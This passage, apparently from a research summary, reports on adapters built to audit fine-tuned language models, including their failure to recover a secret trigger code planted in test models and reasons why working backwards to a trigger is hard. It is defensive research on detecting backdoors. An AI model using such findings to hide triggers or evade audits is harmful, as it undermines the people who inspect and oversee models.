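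These adapters work only for the kind of change they were trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Someone examining an unfamiliar model would therefore need to know roughly what to look for. Real fine-tuning also usually changes many things at once. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets could help.

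The adapters also failed when Goel and colleagues trained them to report the secret code instead of the topic, getting none right in 100 attempts on each of five base models. The researchers suggest that recognising a trigger may be easy for a network while working backwards to it is hard, as with a password check that stores only a scrambled version of the password. The vocabulary search in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* avoids working backwards by trying every token, but it might not do much better here. A wrong code leaves these models' behaviour unchanged, which suggests that their training data included wrong codes too. The keys would then point to digits in general, and the search would still have to find the right three digits.
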